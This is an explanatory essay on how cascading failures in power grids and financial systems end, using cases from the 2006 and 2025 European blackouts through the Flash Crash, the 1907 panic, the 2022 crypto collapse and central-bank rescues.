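On 4 November 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off two circuits over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. About half an hour later, an overloaded line tripped, others followed within seconds, and the continental grid broke into three parts. UCTE, then the association of continental grid operators, reported in 2007 that the western part had been importing about 9,000 MW from the rest, roughly 5% of its demand. Its frequency fell to about 49 Hz. Relays then cut off some 17,000 MW of customers, and the frequency recovered. More than 15 million households lost power, but no country went completely dark, and operators had reconnected the three parts 38 minutes after the split.

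Load shedding had to cover almost twice the original shortage because around 10,000 MW of generation, including many wind farms and small plants, tripped as the frequency fell. The smaller grid that failed in 2003 had the same weakness, but this time load was shed fast enough to make up for the lost generation. The 5% shortage, spread over most of western Europe, was much milder than the one in Detroit.

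The same kind of defence failed completely on 28 April 2025. The latest account is the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by a panel of 49 experts under ENTSO-E, the current association of European grid operators. The problem was excessively high voltage, and the panel calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce it and push voltage up, while generators and coils called shunt reactors can absorb it and bring voltage down. Around noon the grid began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by switching on more lines and reducing the flow to France, which left lines more lightly loaded, and voltage rose. Spain's renewable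 plants ran at a fixed ratio between active and reactive power, so they could not respond to voltage. Some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

At 12:32:57 a protective device disconnected a transformer near Granada that was feeding 355 MW into the grid. The plants behind it had been helping to hold voltage down, so losing them pushed voltage up further. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW of solar generation tripped in Badajoz, and then 928 MW across five provinces. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) puts the total lost by 12:33:18 at 2.5 GW, all of it in Spain, and identifies this as the point of no return.

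From then on the frequency fell too, and relays in both countries began to shed load. The frequency dropped to 48 Hz, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout in Spain*. The alternating-current lines to France opened at 12:33:21 because the generators on either side were no longer in step. A direct-current link to France kept operating at constant power and, according to Power Magazine, was still exporting from Spain until 12:33:24. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all the load in both countries.

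ENTSO-E concludes that load shedding could not have stopped the Iberian blackout because the problem was overvoltage. Relays that disconnect customers correct a shortage of active power, but this shortage arose because generators had disconnected in response to high voltage. Disconnecting customers also leaves lines more lightly loaded and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, so it may have made the overvoltage slightly worse. ENTSO-E's panel wants to modernise the defence plans to cover fast voltage changes.

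The separation from France did protect France. A small area near the border lost power briefly, and the rest of Europe noticed no disturbance. LoSchiavo (2026) gives the capacity of the links as 1.4 GW of alternating-current lines and 1.4 GW of direct current, together less than a tenth of the load that Spain and Portugal lost. Links that small could not have carried much of the disturbance into France, or much help to Spain and Portugal. After the collapse, the undamaged grids in France and Morocco supplied power to restart the Spanish one. Restoration still took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation.

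Early evidence suggested that a lack of inertia did not cause the Iberian blackout, although many commentators blamed it because solar panels were producing more than half the peninsula's power. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, judged that there was plenty of inertia, because many conventional generators were running at minimum output, and that reserves could have covered the loss of 2 GW. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), states that neither too much renewable energy nor a lack of inertia caused the collapse. More inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency after 12:33:18, but it would have done little to stop the rise in voltage, which had begun earlier. The couple of extra seconds would have helped only if some device could have used them to lower the voltage.

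Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, notes that this was the first blackout of the peninsula in the Spanish system's history, and that the serious incidents of 1977, 1987 and 1994 never became one. None of those earlier incidents had tested the defences against a cascade of overvoltage trips.

### Whether a blackout runs out of load

A blackout that met no barrier would eventually end because no load would be left to overload the lines. The Iberian cascade ended this way inside the peninsula, after 100% of the load was lost, and the cascade ended in roughly the same way in Cleveland and New York City. The Eastern Interconnection as a whole did not lose all its load.

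Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and their colleagues built a simulated grid called OPA. Within a simulated day, lines fail at random or because they are overloaded. After each failure, the model rearranges generation and sheds as little load as it can, repeating this until no more lines fail. Over simulated years, growing demand pushes the grid closer to its limits, and strengthening the lines that failed in blackouts moves it further away. The simulated grid settles at a loading where blackouts of every size occur. Carreras's conjecture that real grids drift towards a reproduction number of 1 is based on this result.

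Records of real outages allow a partial check. Hui Ren and Dobson (2008) studied nine years of line outages on a system of about 200 lines, and estimated that each outage led to about 0.25 further outages on average. At that rate, a typical cascade ends almost at once. If this average, R, stayed at 0.25 at every step, a thousand triggers would lead to about one outage at the fifth step (1,000 × 0.25⁵).

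But R is not fixed. Dobson later found, in a larger record from the American north-west, that propagation rises as a cascade continues, though it stayed below 1 on average. If R were 0.25 at the first step and then 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 (round numbers for illustration), the figure for the fifth step would be about 21 per thousand. Each lost line adds to the burden on the others, so cascades that get past the first steps are much more dangerous than the average suggests. An average over nine ordinary years is also a poor guide to a few minutes like those after 16:08:59 on 14 August 2003, when each failure was plainly causing more than one other.

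The record of blackout sizes fits this picture. The Task Force reported that large North American outages between 1984 and 1997 were more frequent than a normal distribution would predict. Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar found strong support for a power law in data up to 2006. Under a power law, blackouts become rarer with size much more slowly than under a normal distribution. They also found that large blackouts in the United States had not become less frequent over time, despite decades of engineering.

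In 2003, Carreras and his colleagues drew the controversial conclusion from their model that some measures preventing small blackouts made large ones more frequent. In the model, small failures prompt upgrades, so a grid with fewer of them gets fewer upgrades while demand keeps growing, and its spare capacity disappears. Foresters make a similar argument against putting out every small fire.

The mechanism is plausible. The Task Force observed that for 10 to 15 years utilities had met rising demand by using existing lines harder, without major new transmission projects, and warned that the shrinking margin made cascades more likely. The flat trend that Hines and his colleagues found is consistent with safety improvements being used up in this way, but also with engineers merely keeping pace with a growing and ageing grid.

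The model's weak point is its assumption that engineers respond only by strengthening the lines that failed. Engineers also learn from near misses and other people's blackouts. After 1965, the whole north-eastern region adopted automatic load shedding, including places where no line had failed. Small failures also don't reliably lead to repairs. A technical note by EPRI describes persistent overvoltage and frequent disconnections of generators and customers in Spain before the 2025 blackout. The claim holds up as a warning against judging a safety measure by small blackouts alone, but there is little evidence outside the simulation that small failures generally prevent large ones.

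### Protection that also spreads failure

The relays that ended the 2003 cascade had also spread it. After the Sammis-Star line tripped, thirteen other important lines tripped between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38 because their zone 3 relays were set to detect faults far beyond their own line. These settings let the relays act when others have failed to clear a fault. Some zone 2 relays in Michigan had similar settings. Both types operated as set, but they measure voltage divided by current and cannot distinguish a distant short circuit from a heavy overload at low voltage.

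According to the Task Force, without these trips the lines would have overheated and sagged until they touched something, perhaps after 20 to 30 minutes. An earlier line had lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. If the grid had stayed stable for even 15 minutes, operators might have recognised the problem and shed load in Ohio. Shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped, about 2.4% of the load the cascade eventually cut off, might have prevented the whole blackout. The area had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage was low.

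So the same relays shortened the time available early in the cascade and later stopped it at the edges. Both effects follow from their purpose, which is to protect a line or generator from damage. Disconnecting the equipment is nearly always right for that purpose, but it is right for the grid only if the rest of the grid can run without it.

Deliberate islanding has a mixed record too. In December 1982, after high winds brought down a transmission tower on the American west coast, a scheme designed to split the western grid into two islands acted too slowly, and the grid broke into four. More than 5 million people lost power. In July 1996, relays split the same grid into five islands as planned, and about 2 million people lost power. The Task Force examined whether a similar scheme could have protected any region in 2003 and advised against it. Separating the grid could have set off swings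 as damaging as the one it was meant to block, and nothing that afternoon would have triggered the scheme in time.

These stops were all built in, most of them in response to a particular disaster. That is a strength in a grid, where engineers can study a blackout for months and change the settings before the next one. It also means that some blackouts stopped early partly because engineers had learned from earlier ones that did not.

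### Tight coupling

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect such failures to recur. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents as a normal result of how they are built. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack. People can pause, improvise and find unplanned substitutes when coupling is loose, but the buffers in a tightly coupled system have to be designed in advance, so they cover only what the designers thought of. Perrow also thought that extra safety devices could make things worse by adding interactions.

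Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled systems with fairly simple interactions. The speed of both blackouts supports his view that they are tightly coupled. The Task Force wrote that a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started." In Spain, the collapse could no longer be stopped 21 seconds after the Granada trip. About 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators could not connect the rest in time because it had to be switched by hand. The zone 3 relays suggest that Perrow underrated the complexity of grids, since these safety devices spread a failure by operating as set.

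Yet coupling is not constant. On 2 July 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, a relay wrongly tripped the line beside it, and the western grid stayed barely stable for 23 seconds before it broke up. When similar conditions returned the next day and voltage began to collapse around Boise, the operator shed load by hand and contained the disturbance. In 2003, too, an hour passed between the first line failures and the loss of Sammis-Star. Operators have minutes or hours to act while a grid has margin to spare, but no time once that margin is gone. Perrow's argument is right about a cascade that is already running, but much weaker about the period before it, when the least disruptive intervention is available.

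Spain's blackout is a harder case for the optimists because the operators had time to act. They saw oscillations at 12:03 and 12:19 and damped them by following an agreed procedure, but the procedure also raised the voltage. ENTSO-E maintains that solutions are already technically feasible, including better voltage control by generators and protection settings that match the grid's needs. These would probably have prevented the blackout, but they will add automatic devices to a grid that already has many, and engineers will have to set them to work with the others.

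## The view that pauses and weak links between markets stop financial cascades

Engineers can decide where a power grid's relays go, but nobody designs a financial system as a whole. Its links multiply because each loan or contract looks profitable to the two firms that sign it, and neither pays for the risk it adds for everyone else. After the crisis of 2007–09, several scientists argued that finance needed firebreaks (weak or missing links between institutions) and automatic devices that slow or pause trading, much like a grid's islands and relays. On this view, a financial cascade stops when it meets a firebreak or a pause, often before it reaches most of the firms and markets it could have damaged.

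### The case for building breaks in

The economist Andrew Haldane, of the Bank of England, and the ecologist Robert May made the best-known case for this view in 2011, in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*. They start from a result May had proved about food webs. If a large number of species, each of which would have a stable population alone, are connected at random, the whole web becomes unstable once m·a² exceeds 1, where m is the average number of links per species and a is their average strength. At a strength of 0.4, a web with six links per species is stable and one with seven is not.

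Their simplest model assumes identical banks that lend to one another. Suppose each has assets of 100, including 20 in loans to other banks, owes other banks 20, and has capital of 4 to absorb losses. One bank loses 24, which is 30% of its other assets. Its capital covers 4 and its lenders lose the remaining 20. If it has four lenders, each loses 5 and fails too. Each of those banks passes on a loss of only 1, split among four lenders, so the cascade ends there. With ten lenders, each would lose 2 and survive. Four lenders would also survive if every bank had capital of 6, because each would lose only 4.5.

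This result counts against simply cutting links, because in this model more lenders make the first step of the cascade less likely. But Haldane and May think two other channels matter more, and neither weakens as it spreads. When failing banks sell assets in a hurry, prices fall for every bank that holds the same assets, whether or not it lent to them. When one bank stops lending to others, the banks it lent to have reason to stop lending too.

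They recommend diversity as well as separation, because falling prices can spread losses between banks that haven't lent to each other. They compare two extremes with N banks and N unrelated kinds of asset, where each asset has a small chance e of collapsing. If every bank holds a different asset, each bank fails with probability e and all of them fail with probability eᴺ. If every bank holds an equal share of everything, they all fail together with probability Nᴺeᴺ/N!. With five banks and e = 1%, spreading the risk cuts each bank's chance of failure from one in a hundred to about 2.6 in a billion, but makes all five failing at once 26 times as likely. Real assets tend to fall together in a crisis, so the actual figures would be far worse in both cases.

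Haldane and May also want the largest and best-connected banks to hold more capital, and they favour modularity, meaning few links between the parts of a system. Their example was the Volcker rule, then a proposal to separate American banks' risky trading from the rest of their business.

In *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013), the physicist Dirk Helbing extends the argument beyond banks. He proposes capping the size of systems, disconnecting affected parts during a cascade, and, where that would be too slow, installing weak components that break first, as a fuse does. He also suggests adding friction, such as a transaction fee that applies only when markets drop. He bases his case for acting early on a simulated epidemic among 2,500 sites, in which healthy sites earn the money that pays for recoveries. Once the money runs out, the infection spreads explosively.

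Critics doubted that such simple models could guide policy. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* quotes the physicist Neil Johnson, who compared trusting such a model to boarding a paper plane as big as an airliner and wanted statistical validation first. The models show how a break could work, but whether real breaks work has to be judged from the historical record.

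### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash is the best-documented case of a pause that appeared to stop a cascade. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators. Bad news about European debt had unsettled markets all day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in price. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and its price often moves before the index does.

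The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume is a poor measure of how many buyers there are, because fast automated traders can pass the same contracts back and forth. This raises volume, and with it the program's selling rate, without adding new buyers. In the 14 seconds before the pause, fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their net holdings.

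By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Among investors taking or cutting longer-lasting positions, sellers sold a net 80,000 or so and buyers bought about 50,000, according to the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), which uses confidential records identifying every account, finds that the usual middlemen could not take the remaining 30,000. The 16 accounts it classes as High Frequency Traders together rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, and the 179 slower Market Makers together held about half that at most.

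So most of the gap was left to traders seeking quick profits from price differences. Some bought cheap futures and sold shares against them, which spread the fall in futures prices to shares. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes disruption spreading to other markets this way within minutes.

Whether the fast traders withdrew from the futures market is disputed. The regulators' preliminary findings in May 2010 were that many active participants had left. But in the version of their paper published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change as prices fell. They had always tended to buy when prices were rising, sell when prices were falling, and get rid of positions quickly. The slower market makers did change, shedding half of a position in about 90 seconds on 6 May, compared with 175 seconds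 on the three previous days. The fast traders therefore made the fall worse without behaving unusually, which makes it harder to detect the danger by watching for changes in their behaviour.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the morning's level. Around that time longer-term sellers were selling 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, so the remaining orders would have lasted three to six seconds. The exchange's software then automatically halted trading, as it was set to do when pending orders would have moved the price by more than six index points, about 0.6%, because there were too few orders on the other side.

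The pause lasted five seconds. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction at a single price, as it does at the start of a normal day. Prices steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

### What five seconds changed

The price rose after the pause even though the program was still selling. According to FOW, the program sold until 2:51, and WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* gives its running time as 20 minutes. If it completed the order, it sold the last 40,000 contracts in under six minutes, nearly three times as fast as before the pause. The company said in its own defence that the E-mini "rallied during our trade", according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

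The change was therefore on the buying side. In continuous trading, a buyer who offers to take contracts during a rapid fall is likely to get them just before the price drops again, because faster traders see the next drop coming and sell to that buyer first. In an auction, orders accumulate and all execute at one price, so being a few milliseconds faster is worth little. For this reason, Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by auctions. The pause also kept the price from falling to levels that would have triggered customers' standing orders to sell (stop-loss orders).

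The 2010 fall ended in the same few seconds as the pause, which supports the view that the pause stopped it. But the software pauses trading only when the order book is nearly empty, and by then the price had fallen more than 5% in 13 minutes with no new information to justify it, so buyers might have come back even without a pause. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds plunged and recovered within 12 minutes without a trading halt. Neither event settles what would have happened in the other, but there is strong evidence that the 2010 fall stopped while plenty of selling was still to come.

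### Why some shares kept falling

The pause covered one futures contract, and many shares hit their lows after it. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares of the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, almost two and a half minutes after the futures began to recover.

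Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had automated systems with their own limits. The price swings tripped those limits, and the firms stopped trading or offered much worse prices while their staff checked whether the data was real. Each halt protected the firm that made it but left fewer buyers for everyone else. Stop-loss orders from ordinary customers then reached a market with almost no bids. Some of the remaining bids were stub quotes, offers to buy at a cent or so that dealers had posted only to meet an obligation to quote a price.

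The New York Stock Exchange also had its own brake, which slowed trading in a share after a sharp move. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' hypothesis that this brake made matters worse because no other exchange had it, so computers could send orders to venues with even fewer buyers. Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”*, report that Procter & Gamble reached its low 83 seconds after New York slowed trading in it, and Accenture 104 seconds after, but 3M reached its low before its brake engaged. These times are suggestive, but three shares are too few to show that the brake caused the worst prices.

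In their view, changing the rules during trading tends to drive buyers away, and pauses that triggered unevenly across venues probably added to the damage. Prices recovered once shares became "stupid cheap" and other investors stepped in. This resembles Mellon's account of a panic, except that these bargains lasted minutes and the exchanges later cancelled many of the trades.

### Halts that failed

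American regulators responded by extending pauses to individual shares and funds. Under the system they phased in from 2013, an exchange halts trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. The other exchanges halt as well, which dealt with the problem in 2010 that some exchanges slowed trading while others did not.

The US system of halting trading in individual securities met its first severe test on 24 August 2015, when share prices opened sharply lower after a slump in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, mostly funds. These funds trade like shares but hold a basket of other securities. Professional traders keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With many of the underlying shares halted or not yet open, traders could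 not value or sell the baskets, so many stood aside. The separate halts had cut the link between the funds' prices and the value of their holdings. One fund holding the S&P 500's companies in equal amounts fell by more than 40%, while the index never fell much more than 5%.

China's attempt was worse. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a market-wide breaker tied to the CSI 300 index of large companies. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day, reaching the second only a few minutes after trading resumed. It hit both again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day, saying its negative effects had outweighed the positive ones.

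The regulator partly blamed the magnet effect, in which traders sell early to avoid being locked in by a halt. Suppose a fund needs cash by tonight and its shares trade at 95. Selling now would push the price down by 1, so it would rather sell slowly. But if a halt comes first, it will have to borrow, at a cost of 4. The expected cost of waiting is 4 times the probability of a halt, so the fund should sell at once if it thinks that probability is above a quarter. Its sale moves the price towards the threshold, which makes a halt more likely when the next fund decides. Near the threshold, the halt rule itself can push the reproduction number of the selling above 1.

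In 1994, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam formally modeled how the prospect of a trading halt can make traders sell sooner. China's rules made this effect strong because a 5% fall triggered a short halt and a 7% fall closed the market, which left traders little time to sell once trading resumed. Helbing's transaction fee for falling markets has the same weakness, since traders would hurry to sell before it applied.

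Yet the breaker was not the main cause of the fall. Investors also feared a weaker currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and the CSI 300 lost about another tenth by the end of January with no breaker in place. Circuit breakers worked better in the United States in March 2020. A 7% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days, and the market did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of them. An industry working group that studied these halts found no significant magnet effect. Shares still kept falling until 23 March because the pandemic was real news. A pause does little to bring back buyers unless they think the price is wrong.

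### The banks' pause of 1907

The largest pause in American financial history was private and came during the panic of 1907. That October, speculators tried and failed to corner the shares of a copper company, and depositors ran on banks connected to the speculators. The panic spread to New York's trust companies, which took deposits much as banks did but held smaller reserves and did not belong to the New York Clearing House, the association through which banks settled payments with each other. On 21 October the bank that cleared payments for the Knickerbocker Trust announced that it would stop. The next day customers withdrew about $8 million from Knickerbocker in under three hours, and it closed. Runs on other trusts followed.

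In this case cutting a link spread the trouble. Different rules and costs had separated the trusts from the Clearing House, and nobody had intended the separation as protection. It limited what the banks owed the trusts but also kept the trusts from borrowing through the banks' mutual arrangements when they needed to.

The rescue and the private measures overlapped:

| Measure | Who paid or took the risk | Kind of stop |
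|---|---|---|
| About $25 million deposited in New York's national banks by 24 October | The US Treasury | Rescue |
| Loans to threatened trusts and to stockbrokers, organised by the banker J. P. Morgan | New York banks and trusts | Deliberate private act |
| Clearing-house loan certificates, from 26 October in New York | Member banks, jointly | Deliberate private act |
| Limits on cash withdrawals, in much of the country until about the end of the year | Depositors | Deliberate private act |

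A bank handed securities to a clearing-house committee and received certificates for part of their value, typically three-quarters. It could then pay other member banks with the certificates and keep its cash for depositors. The members shared the loss if a borrowing bank failed, so no bank had a reason to refuse another's certificates. Clearing houses and firms elsewhere issued smaller notes that people received as wages and spent in shops. The economist A. Piatt Andrew estimated in 1908 that all such substitutes for cash totaled about $334 million.

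That is over 13 times the Treasury's deposits of 24 October, but the two sums are not equivalent, because the Treasury supplied cash when New York had least of it, while most certificates could only circulate between banks. The deposits also came first and may have kept the New York banks open for the two days it took to agree on certificates, so 1907 does not show that private measures would have sufficed. It does show that little public money was involved once the banks had agreed to stop paying out.

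The limits on withdrawals removed the reason to run, since depositors now gained little by being first in the queue. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that this saved sound banks that would otherwise have had to sell everything at once, and that a similar restriction in 1930 would probably have prevented many of the failures that followed. But a pause in withdrawals also stops payments. Employers struggled to find cash for wages, currency sold at a premium of up to about 4%, and the country had a severe recession. Gold from Europe helped rebuild reserves during the pause.

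### The crypto collapse of 2022

The 1907 panic spread through institutions that the whole economy depended on. In 2022 a comparable cascade destroyed much of the crypto industry but did little harm outside it.

The cascade began in May 2022 with TerraUSD, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. Its issuer tried to maintain that value by letting anyone exchange a TerraUSD for one dollar's worth of newly created Luna, a second token, rather than by holding dollars. Redeeming one TerraUSD created an eightieth of a Luna when Luna traded at $80, and a hundred Luna once the price had fallen to a cent. Redemptions increased the supply of Luna while people were trying to sell it, which lowered the price and made each later redemption create more. The two tokens lost about $40 billion in value within days.

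The losses passed to lenders through loans, as in Haldane and May's model. The hedge fund Three Arrows Capital had bought Luna and borrowed from many crypto lenders, and it defaulted in June. Celsius, a lender that had promised high interest to the public, froze withdrawals on 12 June and went bankrupt a month later. Voyager, which had lent Three Arrows more than $650 million, failed in early July. The freeze at Celsius resembles the restrictions of 1907 but ended differently because Celsius was insolvent and had no clearing house whose members would share its losses.

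The exchange FTX then appeared to stop the cascade by offering a credit line to the lender BlockFi. In November customers discovered that FTX had lent their deposits to an affiliated trading firm and could not repay about $8 billion. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November. BlockFi, which the rescue had tied to FTX, followed on 28 November.

Between November 2021 and the end of 2022, crypto's total market value fell from nearly $3 trillion to less than $1 trillion. No government rescued the crypto firms, yet large banks were barely affected. In data collected by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, 19 large banks reported crypto exposures of about €9.4 billion at the end of 2021. This was 0.14% of their total exposures, or 0.01% when banks that reported none are included. These figures suggest that the losses did not spread to large banks because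 the banks had so little exposure to crypto. In October 2022, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main American financial regulators, concluded that crypto could threaten financial stability if its scale or its links to the traditional system grew without proper regulation.

Silvergate, a small California bank, was an exception. It held deposits for crypto companies and ran a payment network among them. In the last three months of 2022, their deposits fell from $11.9 billion to $3.8 billion. Silvergate sold bonds at a loss of more than $700 million and borrowed $4.3 billion from a Federal Home Loan Bank, one of the cooperatives that Congress set up to lend to their members. This was not a rescue in the usual sense, but the lending was possible only because of public backing. On 8 March 2023, Silvergate announced that it would close and repay its depositors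 in full.

### March 2023

On the same day, Silicon Valley Bank revealed that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, and 94% of their deposits were uninsured. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for about $100 billion more for the next morning. Together, these came to over four-fifths of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022. Regulators closed it on 10 March. Customers of Signature Bank in New York withdrew about a fifth of its deposits the same day, and regulators closed it on 12 March.

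Crypto was only a small part of the trouble. Signature had many crypto customers, but Silicon Valley Bank's losses came from long-dated bonds whose value had dropped when interest rates rose. American banks together had about $620 billion of such unrealised losses on their securities at the end of 2022. The banks lacked diversity, in Haldane and May's sense, and the cascade did not need loans between them because depositors only had to notice that their bank resembled the one that had just failed. Neither separating crypto from banking nor limiting interbank lending could have stopped this.

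The weekend of 11–12 March was also a pause, but it did not restore confidence the way the 2010 pause had brought back buyers. On the Sunday evening, the authorities guaranteed every deposit at both failed banks, and the Federal Reserve offered all banks loans of up to a year against their bonds at face value, even though the bonds had fallen in price. Both measures were state rescues. On 16 March, private banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic, another threatened bank, but it still failed on 1 May.

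The rescue also helped crypto. Circle, the issuer of the dollar token USDC, had $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves at Silicon Valley Bank. Losing all of it would have left about 92 cents in reserves per token, yet USDC traded below 88 cents that Saturday. It recovered after the Sunday announcement. Losses had spread from a bank to crypto through a link that was too weak in 2022 to spread crypto's losses to the banks.

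### Which breaks were planned, and which remain

| Break | How it arose | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in the futures market, 2010 | Planned, to protect against sudden gaps in the order book | Still in use, with halts for single shares added |
| Limits on withdrawals, 1907 | Improvised by banks, often without legal authority | The Federal Reserve and deposit insurance largely replaced them |
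| Separation of deposit-taking from securities trading in the United States | Planned, in the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 | Congress repealed the main barriers in 1999 and restored part of the separation through the Volcker rule |
| Gap between crypto and large banks, 2022 | Partly accidental, partly the result of cautious supervisors | Narrower since 2024–25 |

Haldane and May show that the share of American banking assets held by the three largest banks rose steeply after the 1999 repeal. Mergers across state lines had also been getting easier, so the repeal may not have caused all of the increase, but it illustrates how a planned break can disappear. Firms on both sides of the break see its cost every year, while its benefit appears only in a crisis that may be decades away.

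Accidental breaks between markets disappear without anyone having to repeal them. In 2022 large banks stayed out of crypto partly because the business was new and disreputable, American supervisors wanted advance notice, and an accounting rule made it expensive to hold customers' tokens. Funds holding bitcoin began trading on American exchanges in January 2024. The SEC withdrew the accounting rule in January 2025, and the GENIUS Act of July 2025 set up a legal framework for dollar tokens that lets banks issue them through subsidiaries. Issuers must back the tokens with safe assets such as bank deposits and short-term Treasury bills.

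The new rules make a collapse like TerraUSD's much less likely, because holders can redeem tokens for dollars from a real reserve. Under the same rules, a run on a large issuer would force it to withdraw deposits and sell Treasury bills, which many other institutions hold. The October 2025 crash did not bring down a bank, so the links between crypto and banks were evidently still weak enough then to contain a shock of that kind. But that crash hit borrowed positions on crypto exchanges and did not test a run on dollar tokens.

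## The view that large financial crises end only when someone intervenes

The run on American banks in March 2023 slowed only after the authorities had guaranteed deposits and offered emergency loans. Many economists think large crises normally end this way. Those who take the strongest form of this view argue that even most crises that seem to have ended naturally had a lender of last resort behind them (an institution that lends in a panic when nobody else will), or a widespread belief that one would step in. For example, someone might buy shares in a crash because he trusts the central bank to keep his broker solvent, and records of rescues would not show this.

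### Bagehot's rule

The English journalist Walter Bagehot gave the classic statement of this view in *Lombard Street* (1873). London's banks kept almost no idle cash of their own and relied on the Bank of England, then a private company. In the worst days of the 1866 panic, nobody could raise £50,000 of new money anywhere else, even against government bonds. Merchants paid their old bills by borrowing against new ones, so when lending stopped, sound firms failed along with unsound ones.

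Bagehot's remedy was to lend early and freely, at a high interest rate, to anyone with good security. Early lending can settle an alarm with little money, while it concerns only a few borrowers and before it spreads to nearly everyone. *Lombard Street* attributes the end of the 1825 panic to a day or two of such lending. In 1866 the Bank of England advanced £45 million in three months. The belief that the Bank would lend mattered as much as the cash, since borrowers often left the money in their accounts there. A report in 1866 that the Bank was hesitating to lend against government bonds made the panic much worse.

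Bagehot believed that banks would have kept their own reserves if governments had never favoured the Bank of England, so he didn't think every banking system needs such a lender. But he thought it was too late to change. His rule therefore describes how to end a panic in a system already built around one lender.

Most countries now have that system. DeLong (2012) says in *This Time, It Is Not Different* that Bagehot's book is still state of the art. The best-known modern follower of the rule is Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the American central bank) in 2008.

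### October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 23%. The *Brady Report* (1988), produced by a government inquiry, blamed much of the fall on portfolio insurance. Funds that used this strategy followed computer models that required them to sell as prices fell, typically more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% drop. They mostly sold index futures, which led other traders to sell shares.

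By reasonable estimates, the models required sales of $20–30 billion within a few days. According to the report's daily figures, the insurers sold about $13.7 billion in shares and futures from 14 to 20 October, although its share data omit the first day. So when prices turned, roughly a third to a half of the required sales had not happened. The rise in prices also cancelled some of these remaining sales, because the models require fewer sales at higher prices.

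The Fed declared before trading opened on Tuesday that it was ready to supply liquidity, meaning ready money for the financial system. Prices turned several times that day:

| Time on 20 October | Event | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Trading begins after the Fed's statement | Dow gains nearly 200 points in an hour |
| 10:00 to 12:15 | Insurers and traders sell futures | Futures fall 27%, and the Dow falls below Monday's close |
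| 12:15 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspends futures trading | Dow gains 125 points in 45 minutes |
| Just after 1:00 | Futures trading resumes | Dow loses almost 100 points in half an hour |
| Around 2:00 | Large companies announce that they will buy back their own shares | Dow gains 170 points by 3:30 |

The statement may have caused the morning rise, but the worst of the fall in futures came later. The buybacks, which came to over $6 billion by the evening, better explain the final upturn, which lasted. They were private decisions, whether the companies wanted cheap shares or to support the price.

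The case for intervention is stronger on the credit side. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) describes how losing traders had to pay the futures exchange about ten times the usual amount before Tuesday's opening. The exchange's members borrowed from four Chicago banks, beyond the banks' normal lending limits, and expected to repay them with loans from New York. The Fed told banks in both cities that it would stand behind this lending, and officials telephoned the heads of the New York banks. Citicorp's loans to securities firms rose to $1.4 billion that day, compared with $200–400 million normally, and the payments arrived in time.

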